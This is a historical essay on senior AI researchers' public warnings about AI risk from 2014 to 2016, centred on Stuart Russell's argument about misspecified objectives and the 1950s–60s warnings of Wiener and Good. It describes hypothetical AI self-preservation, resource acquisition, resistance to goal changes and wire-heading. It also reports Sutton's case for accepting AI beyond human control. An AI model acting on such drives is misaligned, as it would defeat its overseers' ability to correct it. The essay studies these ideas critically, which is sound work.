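# Mainstream AI scientists and public warnings about AI risk, 2014 to 2016

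## AI researchers and long-term risk before 2014

Between 2014 and 2016, several senior researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) began to say publicly that future AI systems might escape human control, and that their own discipline should work on preventing this. The most prominent was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook. The worry was decades old, but it had come mostly from mathematicians, philosophers, futurists and novelists. The AI establishment (textbook authors, presidents of learned societies, journal editors and heads of major laboratories) had largely ignored it. At the time, "long-term risk" meant dangers from future AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Research on making AI systems do what people intend, and on preventing serious harm from them, is now called AI safety.

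### Basic terms

In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) write that AI research over the preceding twenty years had largely focused on intelligent agents, which are systems that perceive and act in some environment. In this research, they write, intelligence means something close to rationality as statisticians and economists use the word, or colloquially, the ability to make good decisions.

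A decision can only be good relative to some objective, so the designer supplies one, commonly a quantity for the agent to maximize. The agent then takes the action that it expects to yield the most of that quantity. This procedure makes no reference to what the designer intended. Russell and colleagues borrow an example from the textbook, in which a designer wants a clean floor but asks a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can empty its own container, it will dump the same dirt and clean it up again, over and over.

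A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all cognitive tasks. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, describes it as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in ability as AI systems design better AI systems. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A superintelligence with a badly chosen objective could pose an existential risk even if it arrived slowly, so doubting an intelligence explosion is not enough to rule out the risk.

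### Early warnings

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, said on BBC radio in 1951 that if a machine could think, it might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" He judged the danger "remote but not astronomically remote". In another talk from about the same time, he said he expected machines to take control at some stage. Turing enjoyed teasing intellectuals, and scholars still disagree over how seriously he meant these remarks.

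In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) discussed programs that learned to play checkers and could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He took this as evidence against the popular assumption that a machine can produce only what people have put into it and must therefore stay under its maker's control.

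Wiener worried that a machine may work so much faster than people that they understand what it is doing only after it has finished, and so "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He also worried about the objective it is given. He compared machines to the magic in folk tales, which always grants wishes literally. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation for the death of his son. With both problems present, the designer gets no second try, so the purpose in the machine had better be the one "which we really desire". His gravest example was a machine that learns to fight a push-button war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game do not match the country's real aims, the machine may win on points even if the country does not survive.

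The statistician I. J. Good added the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so Good was only partly the prophet of disaster that later writers often make him. He also wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". An article on Gizmodo points out that people who quote this sentence tend to drop the condition, as Chalmers did.

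Chalmers still usefully set the argument out in premises. The first is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The second is that if there is, AI more intelligent than any human will soon follow. The third is that if that happens, superintelligence will follow soon after. Each premise assumes that nothing gets in the way, such as a nuclear war or a decision to prevent the research. Chalmers allowed centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the others. He thought the bottleneck was software. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought the odds of it arriving before 2100 were somewhat better than even.

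He conceded that the argument requires intelligence to be comparable across systems and the gains not to shrink too quickly. Good's reasoning makes it plausible that each machine could design a better one, but leaves open how much better. If every generation brought half the improvement of the last, intelligence would level off. Thorstad later focused his criticism on the hypothesis's growth assumptions in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, arguing that they lack enough support and that neither Chalmers nor the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom overcame the case for scepticism.

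### Outside the AI departments

By 2013 three organisations worked on long-term risk from AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, was independent of any university. Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, led the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk was at Cambridge. None of the three was part of an AI department, and people who built AI systems had no particular reason to read their work.

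This is a matter of academic legitimacy, or how far a discipline accepts a subject as proper research. Signs of it include publications, funding, academic posts, teaching and the opinions of peers, which all depend on each other. A doctoral student needs a supervisor with a post, and the supervisor needs grants. Grant panels look at publications, and reviewers judge papers partly by what their colleagues think of the subject. A topic that starts without legitimacy can lack it for a long time, however good its arguments are, because hardly anyone has a professional reason to examine them.

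Chalmers observed that although Good was an eminent academic, his article went largely unappreciated, and that later discussion of his argument took place mostly on internet forums, in popular books and at the Singularity Institute's workshops. He guessed that the "highly speculative flavor" of the idea put academics off.

AI researchers probably had further reasons for keeping their distance. Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. The field had also been hurt by its own promises. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell describes one bubble that burst in the late 1960s and another that followed the commercial boom in expert systems in the 1980s. Researchers who remembered either would be reluctant to endorse a forecast about superhuman machines. That caution was sensible, but it did not answer Good's argument. An argument can go unanswered because it is sound or because nobody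 thinks it worth answering, and outsiders can't easily tell which. Chalmers's article did draw responses, and Chalmers acknowledges 26 contributions to a symposium on it, but it appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which is not where people make careers in AI.

### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

The AI establishment examined long-term risk once. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research commissioned a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main learned society in the United States. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The panel's terms of reference, which AAAI keeps on its website, cite Good's intelligence explosion and include responding to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences".

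The panel's 25 members were a strong sample of the discipline's leadership. They included Tom Mitchell, Thomas Dietterich, Barbara Grosz, Oren Etzioni, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Manuela Veloso. The panel did not include Russell or anyone from the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute.

After some months of email and telephone calls, most of the panel's members met at Asilomar in California on 21 and 22 February 2009. The site recalled the 1975 meeting there, where molecular biologists discussed the dangers of their own work on recombinant DNA. In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote that the comparison was limited because the biologists had met during a moratorium on a technique that was advancing very fast, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

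Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The subgroup on these fears discussed them alongside science fiction and the writings of the futurist Ray Kurzweil. It suggested explaining to the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were and turning attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges".

The panel still recommended research, some of it directly relevant to control. Members agreed that better methods for understanding and verifying the range of behaviours of complex computational systems would be valuable for minimising unexpected outcomes. Some wanted a proper definition of "intelligence explosion", and expected technical work to clarify how likely its different variants were and what risks each would bring. A second subgroup, on shorter-term problems, asked for work on privacy, on machines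 that can explain their reasoning and uncertainties, on smooth handovers between automated and human control, and on defences against malware that learns. The third, on law and ethics, considered who is liable when an autonomous system makes a serious mistake in medicine or in the targeting of weapons, and how people are affected when machines display feelings they do not have.

The panel's scepticism is about as good a guide to expert opinion in 2009 as one could ask for, but it does little to answer Good or Wiener. Horvitz and Selman mention a "rationale for the overall comfort of scientists" without explaining it. The closest they come to giving a reason is their remark about slow progress, which they make while discussing something else. No final report seems to have followed. A volume of essays on the singularity reprinted the text in 2012, still under the title *Interim Report from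 the Panel Chairs*.

The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence gave the findings a one-hour session in July 2009, according to its programme. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a talk he gave about five years later, Selman recalled the general feeling that developments needed careful study but no urgent action. He said the warnings came from outside AI and struck the panel as too alarmist. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traces the long-running Stanford project of that name back to the panel.

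### Stuart Russell

Russell was already an established AI researcher when he took up the subject. Born in England, he studied physics at Oxford, earned his doctorate in computer science at Stanford and was a professor at Berkeley by the mid-1980s. In 1995 he shared the Computers and Thought Award, one of the main honours for AI researchers. The same year he and Peter Norvig, later head of research at Google, published *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. According to MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013), 1,200 universities used the book and it was the 22nd most-cited publication in computer science.

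The first edition ends with a section titled "What If We Do Succeed?" Russell traces the question to a scene in David Lodge's novel *Small World*, in which a young literary theorist asks a panel of eminent rivals what would follow if everyone agreed with them. None of them has thought about it. Russell felt that the same question could embarrass the leaders of AI, who had always aimed at human-level or superhuman machines but had given little or no thought to what would happen if they succeeded. He told Quanta Magazine in *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) that people in AI weren't really considering it, and that "probably it was just too far away". His own section came to no firm conclusion. In *Defining Intelligence*, a conversation for the website Edge, he remembered the view in 1994 as "fairly balanced" between benefits and dangers.

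The third edition, published in 2010, treated the risks less evenly. It lists six risks of developing AI. As MIRI noted, the first five get a paragraph or two each, while the last, that success might mean the end of the human race, gets three and a half pages. The book also cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Singularity Institute, on the difficulty of guaranteeing that an AI system is "Friendly", his word for reliably beneficial to humans. A post on the forum LessWrong, *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, reproduces the passage. The subject had thus entered a textbook while most of the field's leaders still thought it far-fetched. It is unclear how many students read those pages, since they are in a philosophy chapter near the end of a very long book, and courses tend to skip such chapters.

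Russell recalled six years later that by 2013 he was convinced that the issue belonged in the mainstream and was "possibly the most important question facing humanity". He names no single event or argument that convinced him, but he says that by 2010 many people, "mostly outsiders", had begun to doubt that superhuman AI would be a good thing. He told Quanta Magazine that the case had become more refined over the previous few years, and that the version he found most convincing concerned a machine that is extremely good at pursuing an objective that isn't quite right. This is close to Wiener's second worry, and it became the core of Russell's public argument from 2014 on.

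Russell first tried out his ideas on an audience in November 2013, at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in south London. He listed five candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity: everyone dies, everyone lives forever, people learn to travel faster than light, a superior alien civilisation visits, or people invent superintelligent AI. He picked the last, because it could bring immortality and faster-than-light travel, if they are possible, and help to avert physical catastrophes. He then asked the audience to imagine that aliens had sent a message saying they would arrive in thirty to fifty years. He said there would be pandemonium, yet the response to the expected arrival of superintelligent AI had been "underwhelming".

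The people in the gallery were mostly retired and not scientists. By the following May, Russell was on the advisory board of the Cambridge centre, along with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark (University of Cambridge, 2014).

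## 2014: the op-ed and Russell's argument about objectives

In April 2014, as the Hollywood film *Transcendence* opened with Johnny Depp as a rogue AI, The Huffington Post published *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014), an opinion piece signed by Hawking, Tegmark, Russell and Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). On 1 May The Independent, a London newspaper, ran a lightly edited version by Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014), *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. In the original, which Wei quotes at length in *We should take Skynet seriously*, they urged everyone, "not only scientists, industrialists and generals", to think about the risks. The newspaper cut the quoted words.

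### Who wrote it and how it was received

Tegmark probably did most of the writing. According to The Week's *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines*, he put the piece together and recruited the other three. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2014), in *Transcendence trailer*, had already guessed that Tegmark wrote it, because it closely resembled one of Tegmark's earlier texts. Russell's share is less clear, though he had used the comparison with a message from aliens in his Dulwich talk five months earlier.

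Russell was the only AI researcher of the four. He, Hawking and Tegmark also sat on the advisory board of the Cambridge centre, one of four institutes that the article names as doing serious work on the problem. Another of these institutes, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), barely existed. The Week traces it to a gathering of 33 people at Tegmark's home that April, and Hawking was a founding member of its scientific advisory board, according to FLI's *Stephen Hawking in Memoriam*. The author credits in The Independent list university posts, prizes and books, but none of these connections. The overlap is not much of a scandal, because people who think a problem is neglected tend to join the few groups working on it. Still, readers could easily have assumed that the four scientists had no ties to the organisations they were commending.

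The press treated the op-ed as Hawking's. The Independent's own headline opens with his name. TheBlaze's *Stephen Hawking's Ominous Warning About Robots* (2014) made robots the subject, although the op-ed never mentions them. TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control* presented Siri as a threat, although the op-ed cites it as an example of recent progress. The campaign Stop Killer Robots reposted the lines about weapons. People who already followed the subject were more struck by Russell's name, since the three physicists were writing outside their expertise.

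### The argument of the op-ed

The op-ed begins with recent progress, such as self-driving cars and a computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and predicts far greater advances in the coming decades. It argues that because everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence, machines that magnify that intelligence might help to end war, disease and poverty. It says success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and perhaps the last "unless we learn how to avoid the risks".

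They discuss the risks from nearest to most distant. In the near term, armies are considering weapons that choose and kill their own targets, and they note that the United Nations and Human Rights Watch have called for a treaty against such weapons. In the medium term, AI may bring great wealth and great economic dislocation, a point they take from *The Second Machine Age* by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee. Both points repeat what others had argued, and neither requires anyone to lose control of a machine, since a weapon or a labour-saving program can do a lot of harm while working exactly as its owner wants.

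For the longer term, they offer an argument of their own. No law of physics rules out an arrangement of particles that computes better than a human brain does. A brain is an arrangement of particles too, so there is no reason to treat human ability as the limit. This is a good argument, and hard to reject for anyone who thinks that minds are physical. But it shows only that such a machine is possible, not whether or when people will find the right arrangement.

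The authors next turn to Good's intelligence explosion. They hedge it with "could" but don't explain why the gains should continue, the gap Chalmers had conceded. They then write that "one can imagine" such technology outsmarting financial markets, manipulating human leaders and developing weapons that people cannot even understand. They assert this without argument, though they at least admit that in their wording.

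The op-ed's whole warning rests on the claim that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, while the long-term impact depends on "whether it can be controlled at all". The op-ed gives no reason to doubt that it can. People will build these machines for purposes that people choose, and nothing in the op-ed rules out a superintelligence as obedient as a pocket calculator.

The op-ed closes by comparing AI to a message from aliens saying they will arrive in a few decades. People would hardly reply "OK, call us when you get here" and leave the lights on, yet according to the op-ed that is more or less the response to AI. The comparison works as a complaint about complacency if one accepts that a similar arrival is due within decades, but most AI researchers in 2014 would not have agreed that they had received any such message. There is also more reason for hope with AI than the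 comparison suggests, because a machine's designers have some say in what it aims at, while aliens would bring aims of their own. The op-ed ends by asking readers to consider what they can do now, and proposes nothing more specific.

Russell had already made a better argument in a conversation with GiveWell, a charity evaluator that was looking into the effects of AI research. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), he saw no clear way to write down a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) that a machine could use to pick the best outcome without risking unacceptable decisions. Training the machine with rewards would not avoid the difficulty, because somebody would still have to define when the reward arrives. None of this appeared in the op-ed, perhaps because it is hard to fit into a short newspaper article about a film.

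The notes also record his view that colleagues avoided the subject because it had long been associated with science fiction and with a fringe that usually lacked strong technical credentials, and because some experts heard it as a technophobic attack on their field. "The Big Picture", a workshop he ran in the late 1990s, gave him the impression that most colleagues were not interested in long-term effects. He thought the main obstacle was the lack of a technical framework. He suggested a retreat of a week or two for about a dozen researchers to devise one, and expected useful results to take a few more years. Government science funders were unlikely to pay for anything before then.

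### Bostrom's book and the exchange on Edge

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave a reason for concern that the op-ed lacked. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, calls two of its claims critical. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a mind as able as Einstein's could in principle want only to count blades of grass. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will find many of the same intermediate goals useful, including preserving themselves and acquiring resources. Together, these claims suggest that a superintelligence with a carelessly chosen goal would be dangerous by default. Bostrom also argued that a single project might pull far ahead of the others. Brundage admired the book but thought it hardly settled this point, and cited the economist Robin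 Hanson, who considered innovation too widely distributed for that to happen. Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended the book, and Musk's and Hawking's remarks kept the subject in the news.

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and musician, responded to these news reports in November on Edge, a website where scientists and writers comment on one another's essays. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) objected to the mythology around the algorithms, but not to the algorithms themselves, some of which he had worked on. He compared this mythology to a religion and said it leads researchers to promise too much, so that funding and careers collapse when they fail to deliver. He said it also hides people's work. Translation software needs new examples every day from millions of human translators, whom nobody pays for them, and talk of an autonomous machine makes it easy to forget these translators.

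Lanier imagined cheap assassination drones that anyone can make on a 3D printer. In one version, disaffected teenagers or terrorists send them to kill people, and in another, an AI does. He argued that the difference matters little because the harm comes from the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world, and society has to deal with that part whoever or whatever directs it.

The complaint about translators is serious whatever one thinks of superintelligence. The drone example is weaker, because Lanier stipulates that the AI does "exactly the same thing" as the teenagers. The long-term worry is about a much more capable decision-maker that would do something else, such as finding actuators that nobody had thought to guard. MIRI made a similar reply in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"*, arguing that humans dominate the planet because of their intelligence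 and that their actuators have little to do with it.

Eighteen people commented on Lanier's essay, few of them AI researchers. The physicist Lee Smolin was puzzled that the people who worried seemed to offer only a prediction based on Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. MIRI replied that it made no such argument. It pointed to a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, in which the median answers were a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024 and a 50% chance by 2050. MIRI added that Bostrom and the reply's author put more weight on later dates.

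The psychologist Steven Pinker thought the pessimists were projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He wrote that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and that despots owe their ambitions to natural selection in a particular species of primate. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, could not see what an AI would gain by making its own program unalterable. Pamela McCorduck, whose view was closer to Bostrom's, agreed that the perils were as real as the benefits and pointed out that AAAI had been holding panels on ethical questions for five years.

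Russell's comment, "Of Myths and Moonshine", appeared after most of the others. The Future of Humanity Institute posted long extracts from it to describe its own position.

Russell conceded that many arguments about AI risk had been unconvincing, especially crude applications of Moore's law and stories in which consciousness and evil intent arise spontaneously. His own concern was "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". He argued that the utility function a designer supplies may not match human values, which are very hard to define. He added that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in existence and to acquire physical and computational resources, because both help it "to succeed in its assigned task".

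This answers most of Pinker's objection. Russell could agree that intelligence brings no desires with it, because a machine with an assigned task already has something to pursue and needs no lust for power. A similar argument, which MIRI spelled out, answers Kelly's puzzle. If someone changes a machine's goal, the machine will probably do less to achieve the goal it has now. Pinker repeated his objection in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), and added that few prophets of doom consider that AI might develop along female lines.

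Russell's second point, about survival and resources, is too broad because he wrote of any sufficiently capable system. The claim applies to agents. He had been more careful in February, when he distinguished agents, which make decisions, from theorem-provers, which only judge whether a proposition is valid. He thought a superintelligent theorem-prover would still be dangerous, but mostly only to the extent that people were willing to act on its results.

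### What happens to the variables left out

Russell then put the argument mathematically. If an outcome depends on *n* variables but the objective depends on only *k* of them, a system that optimises the objective will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. The result may be highly undesirable if people care about one of those variables. Like Wiener, he compared this to old tales of wishes that come true too literally, such as that of King Midas.

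This happens because the variables usually depend on the same money, land, time or energy. Resources that go to a variable outside the objective do not help achieve the objective, so a good optimiser will take them away.

A simple example, not Russell's own, shows the effect. A town has ten units of land to divide between housing, *x*, and parks, *y*. Residents value both, with diminishing returns, so suppose the true value of a plan is √*x* + √*y*. The designer forgets about parks and tells the machine to maximise √*x*.

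| Housing (*x*) | Parks (*y*) | Machine's score, √*x* | True value, √*x* + √*y* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.45 | 4.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The machine builds on all the land. Its score is 41% higher than with an even split, but the true value is 29% lower. Most of the damage comes from taking the last of the parkland. The residents lose about 0.02 from the first unit taken and 0.84 from the last. A weak optimiser that moved the town only slightly away from an even split would do almost no harm and would reassure anyone who tested it, but a stronger one with the same objective would remove the parks altogether.

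Including the missing variable helps a great deal, even with an inaccurate weight. If the designer gives parks half their proper weight, the machine chooses eight units of housing and two of parks, which yields 95% of the best possible value. At a tenth of the proper weight, it chooses about 0.1 units of parks, which yields 77%. So the designer can get the weights fairly wrong without disaster, as long as nothing important is missing from the list. That is easy to check with two variables, but nobody has a complete list of what people care about.

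Russell wrote "often", and there are several ways for the claim to fail:

- The variables may not compete. If the parks are on a flood plain where nobody can build, the machine gains nothing by touching them, and they stay as they were.
- The machine may need the neglected variable. If planning law requires a unit of park for every unit of housing, the most housing it can build is five units, and the residents get the best plan by luck.
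- The extreme may be harmless. If people valued only the total, *x* + *y*, every split would be worth ten.
- The objective may be limited. A machine that needs only five units of housing has no use for the rest, although one that was unsure whether it had really reached five might go on building to make certain.

The outcome can also be worse than in the table. If the true value were *x* times *y*, so that each was worthless without the other, the machine's plan would be worth nothing.

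How often real variables compete depends mostly on how much the system can affect. A chess program can sacrifice its queen, but nothing people value outside the game. If a system could act across the whole economy, its objective would often compete with other things people value, because most of them use up land, energy or materials. In effect, Russell answered Lanier's point about actuators by saying that they are already in place. A capable decision-maker would have access through the internet to "billions of screens and most of our infrastructure", and could have an irreversible effect on humanity.

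AI researchers could assess this argument in a way that they could not assess the op-ed, because it uses the field's vocabulary of objectives and optimisation, and anyone in the field can check the central step on paper. It also made the problem the field's responsibility, since AI research had always aimed at better decisions, whatever the utility function, and companies were by then spending billions a year on that goal. But the argument does not address timing, which Russell tried to deal with in a different way.

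### Moonshine

The title of Russell's comment comes from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a world authority on radioactivity, dismissed hopes of getting power from the transmutation of atoms as "the merest moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of a chain reaction driven by neutrons. Russell concluded that the time between an expert declaring something impossible and someone having the idea that makes it possible may be hours, rather than the centuries that Rodney Brooks suggested.

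Brooks was a good person to answer because he had co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and had just told everyone to relax in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), carried by the website Robohub. He argued that deep learning can pick out videos that contain cats without any grasp of what a cat is, and that the Roomba cleans a house without knowing that houses exist and treats a person like any other obstacle. He said a malevolent AI would have to form intentions and understand people well enough to outwit them, and that building one would take thousands of researchers "most likely, centuries".

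Brooks's reply to fears of malevolence is reasonable, but a machine with a badly chosen objective can be dangerous without being malevolent. A Roomba that treats people as just obstacles has an objective that leaves something out, and it is safe because it is weak. Brooks made a stronger argument when he said that a machine has to understand a great deal about the world before it can do much damage to it.

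On timing, he cites an analysis by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of human-level AI, in which experts did no better than anyone else and tended to put its arrival 15 to 25 years ahead. He reasonably concludes that no one knows when it will arrive. But that uncertainty also applies to his own estimate of centuries, which looks much too long from 2026.

Russell's analogy has its own weaknesses. Szilard had his idea within hours, but he did not demonstrate a fission reaction in uranium until March 1939, five and a half years later. Russell kept telling the story, and according to the NZ Herald, twelve years passed between Rutherford's remark and Hiroshima. That is fast, but it would leave some time to prepare. The analogy also rests on a single case, chosen because the expert was wrong, and experts have dismissed many things that never happened. Brooks thought that AI lacked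 many separate things, so one insight would not be enough.

Russell thought it enough to have a convincing argument that the chance of disaster was "more-than-infinitesimal", and he didn't claim that the story proved anything. That standard is defensible for a risk to everyone alive, but it is low enough that many far-fetched disasters would meet it. The argument about objectives gives a better reason to single out AI.

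### "Provably aligned"

Russell wanted the field to change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". He thought AI researchers should treat value alignment, which means making a machine's objectives match what people want, as part of their job, just as nuclear fusion researchers treat containment. They would need it even for fairly unintelligent systems that operate around people. He thought restricting basic research would be infeasible and misdirected, and he said that no one in the field was calling for it.

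The phrase is odd, because a proof would require an exact statement of human values, and nobody has one. When Quanta Magazine asked Russell about it in March 2015, he called it "deliberately provocative". He hoped to prove only that a machine would learn most of people's values from their behaviour, and that it could not be very harmful if it had the basics right. The example of the half-weighted parks suggests that this hope is not foolish. One way to learn the values was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches what people do and infers what they are trying to achieve. For example, a household robot that sees its owner grind coffee beans every morning should work out that coffee matters to the owner.

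Where people's values conflict, Russell suggested that machines might err on the side of doing nothing, though he conceded that this could be difficult. He expected commerce to help. If a robot found no food in the house and cooked the cat for the hungry children, people would be put off buying robots, so manufacturers have a strong incentive to get values right. That incentive is much weaker for flaws customers can't see, such as those in a machine that behaves well in the home and would go wrong only if it had greater powers.

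Russell acknowledged how little anyone could prove. He thought it would be relatively easy to prove that DQN, a Google DeepMind program that had taught itself to play Atari video games, could never change its goal of raising its score. But DQN can act only inside the game. A machine with a robot arm could reach into the console and alter the mechanism that produces the score, which is known as wire-heading. It is harder to prove that such a machine would never do this.

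Russell pointed to work on air traffic control as an example for systems that act in the physical world. Engineers describe the aircraft very conservatively, for instance by assuming only that their acceleration stays within certain limits, and then prove that no two will collide. The proof holds as long as the real aircraft stay within those limits, but nobody had a comparable description of human values.

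Programs that rewrite themselves raise a further problem. Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. If a machine could turn itself into any program, nobody could prove that all the possible results were safe. Russell thought the real range might be narrower, because a system rewrites itself based on its existing program and its experience, but he said that little was known about this. He also did not know whether a value function good enough for the machines of the time would stay good enough as they became more intelligent, or whether designers would have to keep correcting its remaining flaws.

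## January 2015: the Puerto Rico conference

From 2 to 5 January 2015, about eighty people met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for a conference called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". It brought leading AI researchers together with people outside the field who had been warning about long-term risk. The conference was much larger than the technical retreat Russell had suggested to GiveWell, and could hardly serve the same purpose with only two and a half days of sessions.

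### Organisers and participants

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which was less than a year old, organised the conference. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the institute, the Cambridge centre and Jaan Tallinn provided funding and organisational support. Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, had co-founded both organisations. All three backers already took long-term risk seriously.

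Nine of the eleven members of the scientific organising committee came from AI. They included Russell and his co-author Norvig; Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired AAAI's sceptical panel; Francesca Rossi, president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence; and Murray Shanahan, a roboticist at Imperial College London. The other three, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, had founded DeepMind, which Google had bought a year earlier. Tegmark and the economist Brynjolfsson completed the committee. AI researchers who considered long-term risk a fringe concern would have found it hard to dismiss these members as fringe. Horvitz and Norvig do not seem to have attended, as they are listed in neither the participants' biographies nor the caption of the group photograph.

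FLI published 77 biographies in a booklet, the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015). Sorting them by main affiliation gives roughly this:

| Group | People | Where they worked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| University researchers in AI and computer science | 20 | Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, Cornell, Alberta and others |
| AI companies | 13 | Google, including DeepMind (11), and the start-up Vicarious (2) |
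| Risk organisations | 20 | Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI, the Cambridge centre, FLI |
| Other academics and analysts | 13 | Mostly economics, law and philosophy |
| Entrepreneurs, investors and others | 11 | Tesla, Founders Fund, GiveWell and others |

Several people fit two groups, so someone else counting might put a few of them in different groups. The caption also names seven people who have no biography, including the writer Sam Harris.

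About a quarter of the participants worked for organisations devoted to risks of this kind, which makes the conference a poor sample of opinion in AI. Some of the university researchers were also already interested in these risks. Nicholas Hay, a student of Russell's, wanted to build systems that learn to share human values. But Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI, and Tom Mitchell, a former president, also attended. Both had sat on the 2009 panel.

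### The programme

The organisers barred the press and applied a stricter version of the Chatham House rule. The usual rule lets people repeat what they hear as long as they don't reveal who said it, but FLI required permission to share anyone's talk or remarks. The stated purpose was candid discussion, and researchers who had watched newspapers turn the Hawking op-ed into a story about robots had good reason to want such a rule.

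Saturday morning had one overview talk on each of the four themes: law, economics, human-level AI and the long-term future. Each theme then had a three-hour session, typically with a few 20-minute talks and a panel discussion. The economics session, on Saturday afternoon, was about how to gain the economic benefits of AI while limiting the harm to workers. Sunday morning's session covered whether, when and how human-level AI would arrive. The programme told speakers to leave the questions of what would happen next and whether machines would have goals until the four o'clock session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" The last session, on Monday morning, was about law and ethics. The programme pointed out that if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 annual traffic deaths in the United States, their makers would face 16,000 lawsuits and get no thanks for the lives saved.

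The most contentious subject came up after a day and a half of more ordinary ones and two long afternoon breaks for small-group discussions on the beach. Its panel was also the most mixed. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk gave the talks. Legg and Shanahan joined the discussion with Yudkowsky of MIRI and Vernor Vinge, a retired computer scientist and novelist whose 1993 essay on the "technological singularity" had predicted the end of the human era. AAAI's panel had discussed ideas like Yudkowsky's and Vinge's six years earlier, but neither man was present.

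The other sessions mixed the groups less. Of the seventeen people who gave talks during the conference, only Bostrom and Tallinn belonged to the four risk organisations. The economics speakers were from MIT, Oxford and the consultancy McKinsey. On Monday Dietterich shared a panel with Google's general counsel and a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, a combination that had little to do with superintelligence.

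### The case for sharing power

Thirteen of the seventeen speakers let FLI publish their slides. In those slides, the speakers disagreed most sharply about whether people should try to control advanced AI at all, and this disagreement came up on the first morning.

Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta is a leading figure in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize reward. In *Creating Human-level AI*, he gave a 25% chance of human-level AI by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 10% chance that it would never arrive. He argued that people are biological machines, so researchers will eventually work out how they function and improve on them. He expected economic incentives to push the work forward and thought there were too many independent actors for anyone to forbid it. To show the pace of progress, he extended a trend in computer Go, which pointed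 to a machine world champion in 2025. Progress was faster than that, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, fourteen months after the conference.

None of this would have troubled the people from MIRI or Oxford, but Sutton then turned to what he called the enslavement problem. He defined a slave as someone who works for another against their will and would stop if not coerced. He argued that slavery makes the two sides adversaries and fails in the long run, so superintelligent slaves would be superintelligent adversaries. He added that "many here are trying to make slavery work". Sutton proposed accepting that some AIs will be outside human control, setting up legal and political institutions for living with them, and including them in "your circle of empathy". He said ordinary humans would inevitably matter less.

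Sutton's argument has some force against plans to confine a machine whose goals differ from people's. It is weaker against value alignment, because nobody would need to coerce a machine that already shares people's goals. Sutton might reply that nobody can count on getting the goals right, but Russell would agree, and thought this was a reason to start work.

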